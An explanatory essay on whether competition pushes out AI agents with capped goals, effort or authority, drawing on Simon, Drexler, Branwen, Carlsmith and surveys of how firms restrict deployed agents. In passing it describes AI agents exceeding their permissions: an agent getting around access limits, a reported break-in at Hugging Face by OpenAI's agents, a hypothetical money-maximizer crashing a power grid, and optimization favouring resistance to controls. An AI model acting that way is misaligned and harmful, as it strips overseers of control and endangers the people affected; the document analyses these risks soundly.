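# Competitive pressure against limited-ambition AI agents

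## What is a limited-ambition agent, and why would competition work against it?

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that works out the steps needed to follow an instruction and carries them out with little supervision. A limited-ambition agent is one whose goal, effort or authority is limited. It may stop when the result is good enough, give up after a certain amount of searching, or lack permission to do more than a narrow job. Some AI safety researchers favor such limits, but competition could remove them, because a firm or state whose agents keep trying to get a better result may outdo one whose agents stop.

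Either the developer or the deployer can impose or remove a ceiling. The developer is the organization that trains the model. The deployer is the firm, person or state body that puts an agent to work and sets its goal and permissions.

### Stopping at good enough

Suppose a traveler wants to fly from Chicago to Lisbon in May. She asks one agent to find a flight under $400. It checks fares until it finds one at $385, reports it and stops. She asks another agent to find the cheapest flight. After finding the $385 fare, this agent goes on to check other airlines, nearby airports, separate tickets for each leg and perhaps tomorrow's prices. The first agent is a satisficer, which stops once a result reaches a set threshold. Economists and psychologists also call this threshold an aspiration level. The second agent is a maximizer, which keeps looking as long as a better result can be found.

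The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" for the way people in organizations decide. *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon 1978) explains that a decision-maker who isn't given all the options must search for them, and a satisficer stops at the first option that meets the aspiration level. Machine learning uses almost the same idea. Under the standard definition in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018), an agent tries actions at random until the average reward of at least one exceeds a level R, and from then on chooses the best action it has found.

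A maximizer that accounts for the cost of searching also stops at some point, so stopping does not by itself make an agent a satisficer. Simon discusses George Stigler's model of a person buying a used car, who keeps looking at cars until the cost of looking equals the expected gain. That buyer is still maximizing and has to estimate both the cost and the gain, while the satisficer needs only the number 400.

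How much a satisficer differs from a maximizer depends on its threshold. If the cheapest fare to Lisbon is $312 and the next cheapest is $330, an agent told to find a fare under $320 can accept only one ticket, and it has to search much as a maximizer would. *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing* (2021) uses a threshold between the best and second-best options in this way to turn a satisficing algorithm into an optimizing one. Simon noted that thresholds rise where good options are plentiful and fall where they are scarce, and he allowed that in the long run a moving threshold might lead to the same choices as optimization that includes search costs. So competition could eliminate restraint by raising satisficers' thresholds, even if no satisficer were replaced.

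An agent can have several thresholds. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) gives the example of a house buyer who has separate thresholds for price, floor size and location and never combines them into one score. An agent can also have an upper limit on the result it aims for. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), the agent plans so that the expected result falls inside a target range, then uses safety and performance criteria to choose among the plans that qualify.

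A threshold alone doesn't determine that choice, so something else must. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily reach its target by becoming a maximizer, since a maximizer of some quantity can expect at least as much of it as a satisficer can. A reader of the post gave the example of an agent that has a target of nine paperclips in expectation and enters a game that starts with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets eight. If it wins, it is offered nine but can refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer it would accept the nine, so it expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 and misses its target. As a maximizer it would refuse them and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets the target.

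Other readers objected that the trouble comes from placing the threshold outside the agent's goal. If the tenth paperclip is worth nothing to the agent, it gains nothing by converting. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximizer with a cap on what it can gain, and he thought the remaining dispute was about words. For competition, the cap matters more than the name, because an agent that gains nothing beyond the threshold has a limited goal.

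### Goal, effort and authority

A ceiling on the goal defines when the task is done. "Find a flight under $400" has such a ceiling, while "increase profit" is an open-ended goal that is never finished. A ceiling on effort limits how hard the agent tries, such as how many fares it compares or how many tokens (the fragments of text that a language model produces) it uses for reasoning. A ceiling on authority comes from outside the agent and limits what it may do, how much money it may spend and how long the job lasts.

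People often confuse these limits, partly because one instruction can contain more than one of them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) uses an example from the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. The $1 million limits the goal, while the $100,000 and the few months limit the agent's authority. Nothing in the instruction limits effort. If the user asked for "as much as you can" instead of $1 million, the goal would become open-ended, but the budget and the deadline would stay the same.

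A maximizer can therefore have narrow permissions. An agent that looks for the cheapest fare, but whose only permission is to read one airline's website, will compare every fare on the site and do little else. A satisficer can also have broad permissions. An agent with full access to an email account, whose whole task is to keep the inbox below fifty messages, could do so by deleting every message. A time limit can restrict either effort or authority. It restricts effort if the agent stops because it judges another hour of searching not worthwhile, and authority if the deployer ends the session after an hour.

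Under competitive pressure, it matters who can change an agent's limits. A deployer can raise a resource budget in a minute, but a tendency to stop early may come from training that only the developer can redo. General theories of agents can easily obscure this distinction. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats resource budgets, escalation to a human supervisor and the decision to terminate all as cases of an agent allocating bounded resources to a goal, which may be a good way to organize software.

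Safety researchers want limited ambition mainly because nobody can write down everything a user cares about, so in practice an agent pursues a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what the user wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed proxy brings about catastrophe, while simple or even random behavior stays safe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that extra resources and continued operation also help with almost any goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that strong optimization favors resistance to controls, because controls block high-scoring actions.

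### The competitive argument

The case that competition will push such agents out has four premises.

1. More ambitious agents deliver more value to whoever deploys them.
2. Deployers can see this and act on it.
3. Those who use more ambitious agents grow or win at the expense of those who do not.
4. Nothing else offsets the advantage.

If all four premises are true, limited-ambition agents become rare, however safe they are. The argument depends on all four, so someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41 percent chance.

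Premise 1 looks strongest for limits on authority. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect agents that act on their own and adapt while in use to have an advantage over systems that cannot adapt or that wait for a human. This tells us little about limits on goals, since an autonomous agent can still stop at $400. The evidence on goals is mixed. Artinger and colleagues, surveying more than sixty years of research, conclude that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing when the decision-maker knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities, but can do better when no one can know them. The opposing argument is that much paid work consists of bounded tasks, which have a recognizable finished state, and that optimizing past this state adds little value or begins to destroy it. Optimization destroys value when it raises a proxy past the point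 where the real value starts to fall, which is called overoptimization. Marklund and colleagues show that, in their model, constraining an agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts disaster and yields valuable outcomes. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that forcing a language model to reject every consideration except one measure of utility would make it less creative and less adaptive, even in pursuing that one objective.

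Deployers can easily act on an advantage, since changing an agent's goal may take only a new line in its instructions. Hadfield and Koh sketch a game in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain with each other. Each person gains from having an agent that is less willing to settle. If both sides choose such agents, they can miss deals that would have helped both, and Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom. One objection to premise 2 is that a deployer often sees only a proxy score, and may be unable to tell whether an agent does the job better or is only better at raising that score.

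Premise 3 introduces selection, the process by which people copy, buy or fund some agents, models or firms more than others. Dan Hendrycks has made the best-known case that selection will work on AI systems much as it works on organisms. The premise is most plausible in positional competition, where the reward depends on doing better than rivals rather than on absolute performance, as when a contract goes to the lowest bidder. It is weaker elsewhere because, as Simon pointed out, an organization needs positive profits to survive, not maximum profits, so a firm with restrained agents may earn enough to stay in business indefinitely.

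Premise 4 dismisses everything outside the contest itself. Hadfield and Koh consider registering each agent to a legally accountable person, and licensing agents for fields such as law and finance. Thresholds suit these arrangements. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) argues that because failure or poor performance triggers a demand for an account, the test for demanding one should rest at least partly on satisficing, though it says the thresholds will probably need revision as conditions change. The case against premise 4 is that liability, licensing and customers' preferences could cost the deployer of an unlimited agent more than the agent earns.

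### Where selection acts

Selection can act in training, in the market for models, in the deployer's instructions, in competition between firms and in rivalry between states. It does not always require rivals. Hammond and colleagues distinguish selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can exist even where nothing can adapt.

During training, a single model can be under strong selection without any competitors. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model so that whatever led to high scores becomes more influential. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes an agent that earns reward for grabbing trash. Training strengthens the internal patterns that lead it to grab when trash is near. By the same logic, a scoring rule that rewards every improvement would strengthen persistence, while one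 that gives full marks for a finished job would allow the model to stop there.

Once a model exists, developers, consumers and regulators decide whether to keep using it, copy it or ban it. A buyer's preference depends on what others have bought. Hadfield and Koh point out that one type of agent may do better in competition against another type, so a firm that was happy with a restrained agent may reconsider when a rival buys an aggressive one.

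The deployer's instructions can change much faster than the model, and an experiment shows that selection can act on those instructions alone. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of twenty agents that all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a deployer writes. The agents solved arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market a wrong answer cost 500, while in the other each token of output cost 1 and errors cost nothing. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a prompt altered from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. No agent knew the rules or received any feedback.

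Average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent in the market where errors cost money, and token use rose from 312 to 443. In the market where tokens cost money, token use fell from 309 to 160, and accuracy, which was not rewarded, fell from 37 to 10 percent. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations that lost two random agents each round, and by comparison with these they could attribute three of the four changes to selection. The exception is the rise in token use, which may reflect a drift toward longer prompts and answers in the copying process itself.

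Agents competed in both markets, but one market favored those that did less. Whether selection favors ambition therefore depends on what the market pays for. The payment rules also bear on Simon's point about survival. By simple arithmetic, an agent in the first market broke even if it was right four times in five, so it needed a good record to survive, but not a perfect one. Still, the experiment varied effort and accuracy on sums with a single right answer. None of its agents had an open-ended goal, and in the market that charged for tokens, no customer left because of a wrong answer.

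Selection between firms is slower and less precise. A firm's survival depends on its prices, staff and luck as well as its agents, so a somewhat better agent may not affect which firms survive. Rivalry between states involves fewer competitors and much higher stakes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if a technology such as superintelligence speeds growth but is dangerous, the countries most willing to take shortcuts on safety could get ahead, and more conscientious actors may lower their own standards to keep up. Limits could then disappear without any state falling.

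## Are the tasks people pay for naturally bounded?

Premise 1 of the competitive argument, that more ambitious agents deliver more value, depends on how much extra work is worth to the person paying for it. In some jobs, extra work soon adds nothing. Another week spent on a tax return that is already correct cannot make it more correct. In other jobs, extra work stays valuable. Each additional basis point (a hundredth of a percent) of return on a $100 million portfolio is worth $10,000. There are also jobs where only rank matters. If a contract goes to the lowest bidder, the second-lowest bid earns nothing, however low it is.

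Whether a task has a finished state can depend on how the client words the request. "Prepare a correct return" is finished once the return is correct, but "get my tax as low as the law allows" may never be, since there could always be another deduction or a better way to arrange the client's affairs. The client gets much the same form either way, so a task may be bounded only because the buyer chose to ask for something bounded.

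### When it pays to stop

A deployer gets the most out of an agent by letting it work until another hour would cost more than it adds to the value of the result. The value an hour adds depends on how much it improves the result and how much the buyer would pay for that improvement. If either is zero, the hour is wasted.

When a task's value levels off, further work adds no value once the task is finished, so even the slightest effort is reason enough to stop. A maximizer that weighs its own effort against the value it adds will stop at that point, and so will a satisficer whose threshold is the finished state. The two would look the same to an observer, and neither would drive the other out of business.

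This assumes that both can recognize the finished state, which often takes some checking. Suppose a completed tax return still has a 2 percent chance of containing an error that would cost the client $1,000, an expected loss of $20. If each check catches half of the remaining errors, the first check is worth $10, the second $5, then $2.50, $1.25 and 63 cents. At $1 a check, a maximizer runs four checks, while a satisficer that only has to be 99 percent sure runs one. But no amount of checking could save the client more than $20 on average, so the maximizer can't gain much of an advantage.

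The portfolio is different. Suppose the first hour of research adds one basis point to the return, the second adds half a basis point, the third adds a third of a basis point, and so on. On $100 million, the hundredth hour adds $100. If an hour of research costs $100, a maximizer stops there. A satisficer with a threshold of five basis points stops after 83 hours. Stopping early costs the owner only about $150, because the skipped hours would have cost nearly as much as they earned.

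Now suppose the cost of an hour falls to $1. The maximizer works for 10,000 hours, while the satisficer still stops after 83, which now costs the owner about $38,000. So if AI makes effort cheap, the pressure against satisficers could grow a great deal on tasks where more work keeps adding value, though a correct tax return would be worth no more than before. The pressure also depends on the stakes. On a $1 million portfolio, every gain is a hundred times smaller, so at $100 an hour only the first hour of research pays for itself.

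### The case for bounded services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues in detail that useful work comes in bounded pieces. It proposes that AI could become very capable, even superintelligent, as many services that each perform particular tasks, with some developing new services and others coordinating existing ones. Someone who wants a spacecraft designed or a patient cared for needs the service to be good, reliable and affordable. The provider doesn't have to be an agent that pursues open-ended goals of its own. Drexler concludes that military and economic competition "do not in themselves call for such agents."

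Drexler suggested that almost every useful job is naturally limited in scope and duration, or can be made so. One of his examples is translation. A system that translates a sentence has no goal beyond that sentence, however intelligent it is. This matters for safety because the subgoals that researchers worry about, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, help mainly with goals of indefinite scope and duration. Pursuing them would waste resources if the system only had to translate a sentence.

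Drexler also argued that competition between providers would reduce that waste by favoring narrowly focused systems. In his view, optimizing an AI system harder for a bounded task tightens the constraints on it, contrary to what people often assume, because effective optimization removes computation that does not serve the task. But pressure to be efficient improves a service only if buyers can see its quality. The simulated market in which Pilgrim and colleagues charged for tokens supports Drexler's argument only partly, because its agents became terser but also less accurate.

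A task can be bounded in Drexler's sense and still keep gaining value the better it is done. A translation has a clear end, but he points out that deep knowledge of chemistry, history or psychology could improve it, and readers may keep valuing the improvement for a long time. A system that looks for the best possible translation could therefore take customers from one that stops at an adequate translation, though its goal would still extend no further than the text. In a case like this, competition could remove the limit on quality but leave the limits on scope and duration, which are the ones that matter for the safety worry about resource acquisition.

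Drexler did see exceptions. He wrote that people might build agents with open-ended goals in the world, such as money-maximizers, and that these pose particularly difficult problems. He imagined a reinforcement-learning system with internet access and the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. If it held a short position (a bet that a price will fall), it could profit by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

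Demand for an AI agent with open-ended goals would come from an owner who simply wants more money. A market in bounded services can supply everything a customer might order, but no single service completes the goal of making more money.

### The case that buyers want agents

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that competition will favor AI systems that act over those that only advise. He was arguing against the idea of "tool AI", which Holden Karnofsky had illustrated with Google Maps, where the software ranks the possible routes and the driver chooses one. Branwen thought this limit on the software's authority would not last, because the human who makes the decisions becomes a bottleneck.

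He based this on Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process can save no more than the time that step took. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even infinitely fast software could only double the system's speed. As the software improves, a firm gains more by removing the supervisor.

Branwen saw the same shift in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mostly picked among moves that programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, sometimes just a slip of the mouse, and the human contribution has since shrunk mostly to preparing openings.

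He also argued that agents learn better than tools. An agent that can choose its own data will look for the examples that teach it the most. The Go-playing program AlphaGo began by predicting the moves in human games, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. He added what he called a trivial proof, that an agent can always decline to act and so behave like a tool. With enough data to learn when acting helps, it should therefore do at least as well as a tool.

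These are good reasons to expect pressure against limits on authority, but much weaker reasons to expect open-ended goals. Branwen wrote that people want outcomes more than advice, and his examples were finding a particular photo, owning a machine that pumps out money, killing Osama bin Laden and arriving at a destination. Only the money machine has no finished state. A game of Go also ends, however hard the program tries to win it. Some of the techniques he lists help a system decide when to stop. With "adaptive computation", for example, a neural network uses more computation on the hard parts of a problem and less on the easy ones.

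Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered whether people will have strong incentives to build capable systems that plan toward objectives and understand how power works in the real world. He noted that some tasks, such as translating text and classifying proteins, don't seem to require this kind of planning, and that specialized systems may need less of it. But he thought there were incentives to build planners, mainly because planning is so useful. Creating and selling a profitable product seems to benefit from it, as do many of the steps involved, such as gathering information, dealing with stakeholders and allocating resources.

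His argument also relies on how useful systems can be built, not just on what buyers ask for. He wrote that if tables can only be made out of flammable wood, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if people would pay more for fire-resistant ones. Likewise, planning systems might be the cheapest way to get a useful service, or it might be difficult to keep planning out of a sophisticated system. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on a book's companion website, similarly claims that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that the laboratories want agents anyway because their users do.

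If this is right, every buyer could order a bounded task and still receive a system with broader tendencies. But Carlsmith was cautious about how much planning useful systems will need. In his view, people have often been wrong when they claimed that an AI must have some ability because humans use it for the same task. Self-driving cars, for instance, manage with little big-picture understanding.

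Carlsmith and Drexler disagree less than one might expect. Carlsmith does not assume that a planner's objectives are long-term, and his definition includes systems that plan only once they have a task, or only for a single action. He notes that many of Drexler's arguments concern self-improving or "unbounded" agents, which are not his own focus. Buyers may well want systems that plan and act, and want them for jobs that end.

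### Who chooses the tasks?

When work is divided into bounded tasks, someone still has to decide which tasks to do. A firm can order a market study, a product design and an advertising campaign, each of which can be finished, but it orders them to make a profit, which is an open-ended goal. If an agent chooses and coordinates the tasks, it is pursuing that open-ended goal, even though every task it orders is bounded.

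One of Drexler's two replies is that coordination is itself a set of bounded tasks, such as asking users what they want, selecting and configuring systems, supplying resources and monitoring quality. He applied this to cancer research, which in practice consists of experiments, models, project management and funding decisions, though it sounds like a single enormous goal. Law and institutional rules already require human oversight of much of this work. The example shows that a firm could divide up the coordinating work, but it leaves open who decides the purpose of the coordination as a whole.

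Drexler's other reply is that people can keep that decision without losing to competitors. He expected competition to lead people to give AI control of missile guidance and financial trading, where speed is critical. In strategy, quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. An executive in a hurry could scan a short list of options and choose by instinct. He expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless someone forced them out.

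Whether this holds depends on how long everything else takes. Suppose a firm spends one day choosing a project and 99 days carrying it out. Removing the human from the choice would save 1 percent of the time. If agents then do the 99 days of work a hundred times faster, the choice takes up half of the cycle, and removing the human doubles the firm's pace. But if 50 of the 99 days are spent waiting for customers and suppliers, and agents can speed up only the other 49, removing the human saves only about 2 percent. By this arithmetic, trading firms have a strong reason to automate the choice of projects, while firms that build houses have hardly any.

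Keeping the final decision may give a person little control if they can't judge the options. Branwen pointed to drivers who follow GPS directions without thinking, and to signs that operational pressure was leading the people who oversee American military drones to approve decisions without scrutiny. If a firm also rewards the advising system according to the profit from the executive's choice, the system has an open-ended goal and a reason to influence that choice. Drexler recognized this danger and recommended advice that is not optimized to win acceptance. A firm that followed his recommendation would get less persuasive advice, but advice it could trust.

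The share of value that comes from choosing the tasks is hard to estimate, but it could well grow as execution gets cheaper. If every firm can buy the same design, coding and marketing services at the same price, a firm can no longer beat its rivals by doing those things better, and choosing the right product matters more. Owners then have a reason to want the best available judgment at the top, but they have a reason to automate the top only if the agent judges better alone than a person does with the agent's advice, as chess programs eventually did.

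A milder version of the problem arises even if people keep choosing the tasks. Someone might set an agent's work each morning and let it plan only as far as the evening. If agents become reliable over longer periods, the deployer can set larger tasks and make fewer choices. An agent told to "launch this product by June" still has a task that can be finished, but it does most of the coordinating that a manager used to do. Similarly, the agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months has a goal with a ceiling, but it makes almost every decision along the way.

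### What measures of paid work show

Benchmarks made from real jobs give some evidence of how often paid work has a finished state. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, draws its tasks from the representative work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. It includes 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product, and covers most of the work activities that the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists for those occupations. In the results from October 2025, the best models were approaching the experts in the quality of their work, and performance had been improving roughly linearly. Models have advanced since, so these results probably understate what agents can now do.

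The tasks are more informative about boundedness than the scores. They show that professionals in a wide range of occupations can take a piece of their work, define the finished product and hand it to someone else. This supports the weaker half of Drexler's claim, that practical tasks *can* be bounded. It can't show what share of paid work is already bounded, because a benchmark of deliverables has to leave out work that never produces one.

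A benchmark that includes only work it can grade makes paid work look more bounded than it is, and the scores don't show by how much. If one accountant spends nine-tenths of the week preparing returns, and another spends nine-tenths of it keeping clients happy and deciding which new ones to take on, the benchmark would take a return from each, and both jobs would look completely bounded. Broad coverage of work activities helps only a little, because advising clients could enter the benchmark as a single memo, even if clients pay mostly for an adviser who is still there next year.

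Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did better with more reasoning effort, more context about the task and better scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it work). Extra effort therefore still improved the result, but its marginal value also depends on what a buyer would pay for the improvement. A comparison with an expert's work doesn't measure this, since a model's memo may be better than the expert's even when the client would have been content with either.

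*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, measures how far AI can automate remote work. A measure of automation can easily mislead as a guide to boundedness, because an agent may fail at a job with a clear finished state if the job is difficult, and it may succeed at many small parts of a job that never ends.

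How people pay may be a better guide than either benchmark to whether a task is bounded. A client who pays a fixed fee on delivery treats the job as finished then, while a commission or a share of the profits rewards every further gain. Tax preparers often charge fees and fund managers often take a share of the returns, as the value curves for their work would suggest. A fixed fee is an imperfect sign of a bounded task, because a buyer may also agree to one when better work would be worth more but is too hard to measure.

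## What limits do businesses put on the agents they deploy?

Most businesses that use AI agents limit the damage that bad work can do, which is possible even when the quality of the work is hard to measure. They let an agent take only a few steps before someone checks in, restrict what it can see and change, and often fix the order of its tasks in advance. Businesses could loosen many of these limits quickly if they saw an advantage in it, so their reasons for keeping them matter to the argument that competition works against limited-ambition agents.

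### How long agents run alone

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents and interviewed 20 teams, across 26 domains including finance, healthcare and law. It found that 68 percent of deployed agents run for at most ten steps before they need user input, and 47 percent run for fewer than five.

These percentages cover only 60 agents, because just 86 of the 306 respondents said that their system was in production or in a pilot, and 60 of those answered the question about steps. Even with a random sample of that size, the true figure could easily be 12 points above or below 68 percent. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers found respondents between July and October 2025 through an agent summit and a research retreat at Berkeley, a meetup on agents in production, and professional networks on LinkedIn, Discord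 and X. People who go to such events are probably keener on agents than most, so the typical firm may be stricter than the survey suggests. But a firm that put few or no limits on its agent and shut it down after an accident would be missing from the results.

Pan and colleagues treat a step as a small action that an agent takes on its own as part of a larger task, such as searching a document store or drafting a reply. But the questionnaire asked about "steps or cycles", so ten steps could mean different amounts of work in different responses. One respondent could have counted every search, while another counted a whole round of searching, reading and drafting as one step.

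The question was also about how many steps can run until user input "is required", so the answers don't separate agents with a short limit from agents with a short task. An agent that answers an employee's question in three steps and then waits for the next one belongs in the lowest category, even if nobody limited its steps. Some of the 47 percent may therefore reflect short tasks rather than caution.

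The interviews show that at least some of the limits are deliberate. Teams capped the number of steps because problems were complex, the agents planned unpredictably, and runs with many steps took too long. When Pan and colleagues added prototypes and research systems to the sample, they found more agents that ran for tens of steps or had no limit. They infer that teams reduce agents' autonomy before deploying them. That is plausible, but they compared different systems, and the more autonomous ones may tend to stay in the laboratory.

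### What agents may see and change

Sixteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used workflows that developers had laid out in advance. One agent for insurance claims always looks up the coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks, in that order. It can decide how to complete each step, but not which steps to do.

Six teams let their agents read but not change anything. One of these agents diagnoses faults in live computer systems and proposes a fix, which an engineer then carries out. Three teams ran agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a mistake can't reach the real system. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but reported that the agent could get around those limits where tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

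Even though they restricted their agents, most of the teams chose the most capable and expensive models they could get. Arun Ramchandran, who runs the software firm QBurst, said by contrast that most enterprises should use cheaper, less capable models for now (Das and Aryan, 2026, *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance*).

Large companies report similar caution. Daher, Fersht and Biswas (2026), in *Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control*, surveyed 505 decision-makers at Global 2000 companies. Twenty-nine percent said that their most advanced agent executes one task, such as sending a reminder, and 31 percent said that it handles "multi-step logic", such as processing an invoice and routing it for approval. The report classes both answers, 60 percent of the total, as simple, rules-based tasks, though an agent could do either without following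 fixed rules. Another 13 percent said that their agent sets goals and replans as circumstances change, and 7 percent said that it coordinates on its own with people or other agents.

Only 12 percent were comfortable trusting agents to access and use sensitive data, but another 53 percent allowed access for particular uses under clear rules.

HfS Research ran this survey in partnership with Infosys, an IT company that sells agentic AI services and so gains from a finding that most firms lag behind. Daher and colleagues rank companies from "exploring" to "pioneering", treat wider autonomy as progress, and recommend that firms redesign their workflows around agents, which is the kind of work Infosys does. Their counts are useful, but their view that limits are a sign of immaturity needs more support than they give it. They found that 59 percent of the pioneers trusted agents with sensitive data,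 compared with 7 percent of the explorers, but this is partly true by definition because they list comfort with autonomous decisions among the typical characteristics of a pioneer. The pioneers also make up only 6 percent of the sample, or about 30 companies.

Limits of this kind haven't stopped agents from spreading. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June 2026. Of respondents at organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent said they were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organizations the figure stayed at 22 percent. These figures measure how widely firms use agents, not how much freedom the agents have, and a company with a thousand read-only agents could count as scaling. Still, large firms probably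 wouldn't have expanded their use of agents so quickly while restrictions were common if restricted agents were of little use. The growth doesn't show how restricted agents would fare against unrestricted ones, because most firms are still using agents to replace people or older software.

Vendors have started to build limits into their products. According to TechTarget's *AI agents need boring rules to do useful work*, Salesforce has added human checkpoints, testing tools, governance controls and authentication for higher-risk work to Agentforce, its agent platform. Salesforce concluded from early use that customers wanted finer control. This is a seller's account of its own customers, but Salesforce also advertises its agents' autonomy, so it had some reason to play down the demand for control.

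The controls matter most for work that must be deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same result. TechTarget puts claims, payments, approvals and employee records in this group, while summarizing customer feedback or drafting a sales message can tolerate some variation. A single agent may do both kinds of work. Amit Verma of the software company Neuron7.ai told Das and Aryan about a system in which some actions run directly, others need confirmation, and a few are never available to the model.

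There is less evidence about what limits consumers want. About 40 percent of the deployed agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues serve people outside the organization, and in the interviews, these agents had particularly tight limits, including fixed sequences of actions and mandatory human approval at critical points. But the firms chose those limits, mainly to protect themselves. Someone booking a flight with her own agent has no compliance department, so she might accept much looser limits, or she might want tighter ones because she is spending her own money.

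### Restricted agents can still be maximizers

Almost all the limits businesses put on their agents are limits on authority, and an agent can obey them while still maximizing its goal. For example, an agent that had to consult a manager after every four messages would be one of the most restricted in the survey of deployed agents, but it could still be told to get the lowest price it can from suppliers.

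Some of the limits also reduce agents' effort. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they commonly cap the number of steps or model calls to keep response times down. In the McKinsey survey, about 20 percent of respondents said that operating costs, including tokens, had constrained their use of AI. Firms with this constraint have a reason to make their agents stop early, at least while tokens stay expensive.

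There is little evidence on whether businesses limit their agents' goals. A fixed workflow often gives an agent a clear end point, as with the insurance claim, but it doesn't require the agent to settle for a good-enough result along the way. The 13 percent of agents that set goals and replan don't necessarily have open-ended goals. Daher and colleagues gave respondents the example of adjusting a project plan when priorities shift, which an agent can do while working toward a goal that someone else set and that has a clear end.

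If firms keep their agents restricted, even for decades, that would show that maximizers are acceptable when someone else controls what they can do, not that satisficers can survive competition. If firms later remove the restrictions, an instruction such as "get the lowest price you can", which did little harm over four messages, could matter much more over four thousand messages.

### Why firms hold back

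Firms might restrict agents because they value predictability for its own sake, because they don't yet trust agents to get things right, or because people need to check the work and only a limited number are available. All three could be true, but they lead to different expectations about what happens as models improve.

A firm that values predictability for its own sake wants an agent to follow the same steps every time and keep a record of how it produced each result. It would want this even if the agent made fewer mistakes than its staff, just as a firm may require two signatures on a large payment no matter how honest its accountants are. If this explanation is right, firms would keep the limits as models improve, at least for payments, payroll and compliance. Limits that a regulator or insurer requires would also remain.

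If firms limit their agents only because the agents are unreliable, the limits should loosen as error rates fall, possibly quickly. Suppose a firm wants nine jobs in ten to come out right, one wrong step ruins a job, and each step has the same chance of going wrong regardless of earlier steps. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time can then take two steps before a check. At 99 percent it can take ten, and at 99.9 percent about a hundred. Firms will probably drop the limits first where mistakes are easy to undo.

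If human review is the bottleneck, better models alone change little. Suppose a nurse needs ten minutes to check an insurance claim prepared by an agent. She can check six an hour whether the agent takes five minutes or five seconds to prepare each one. The firm gets more from its agents only when checking takes less human time. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, including the one with the insurance agent, use a second model to score each answer. People check the answers with low scores and a random sample of the rest. If the second model passed 80 percent of claims, and the nurse checked a tenth of those along with all the claims that didn't pass, she would check 28 of every 100 claims. She could then oversee more than three times as many claims as when she checked them all.

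The interviews fit the reliability explanation best. Teams said they constrained their agents to make them reliable, and 11 of the 29 survey respondents who ranked their challenges (38 percent) put technical performance, which includes reliability, first. The executives whom Daher and colleagues surveyed gave more varied reasons for not delegating more of their own work. Forty percent worried that errors could affect customers, performance or compliance, but 47 percent mentioned data privacy and behavioral tracking, 29 percent expected to lose visibility or influence, and 28 percent wanted to keep final control. A more accurate model would do little about the last three concerns.

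More capable models may not be more reliable either. Ramchandran saw a conflict between a model's capability and how well it stays aligned with what its users want, and the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gave firms a reason to restrict even the strongest models. Firms also face obstacles outside the model. In the HfS survey, 44 percent said their data and infrastructure weren't ready for autonomy, and a better model can't make up for records that arrive a day late. So even if reliability were the main reason for the limits, they would probably loosen more slowly than models improve.

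Software offers some support for the view that the real constraint on agents is the difficulty of checking their work. Compilers and tests can check much of the code an agent writes automatically. The only team of the 20 that let its agent explore freely was using it to migrate code, in a sandbox with rigorous automated checks. In insurance, by contrast, a firm may not learn that an agent was wrong until there is a financial loss or a delayed approval. One team is very little evidence, but if the pattern holds, firms will give agents more autonomy where the work is easier to verify, and could keep restricting them in some kinds of work however good the models get.

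Pan and colleagues suggest that human oversight could last as a deliberate part of the design. Their data support this only weakly, because the reasons teams gave were mostly about present shortcomings. A one-time survey also can't distinguish a lasting preference from a temporary precaution. That would require tracking whether the same firms loosen their limits on the same work as error rates fall.

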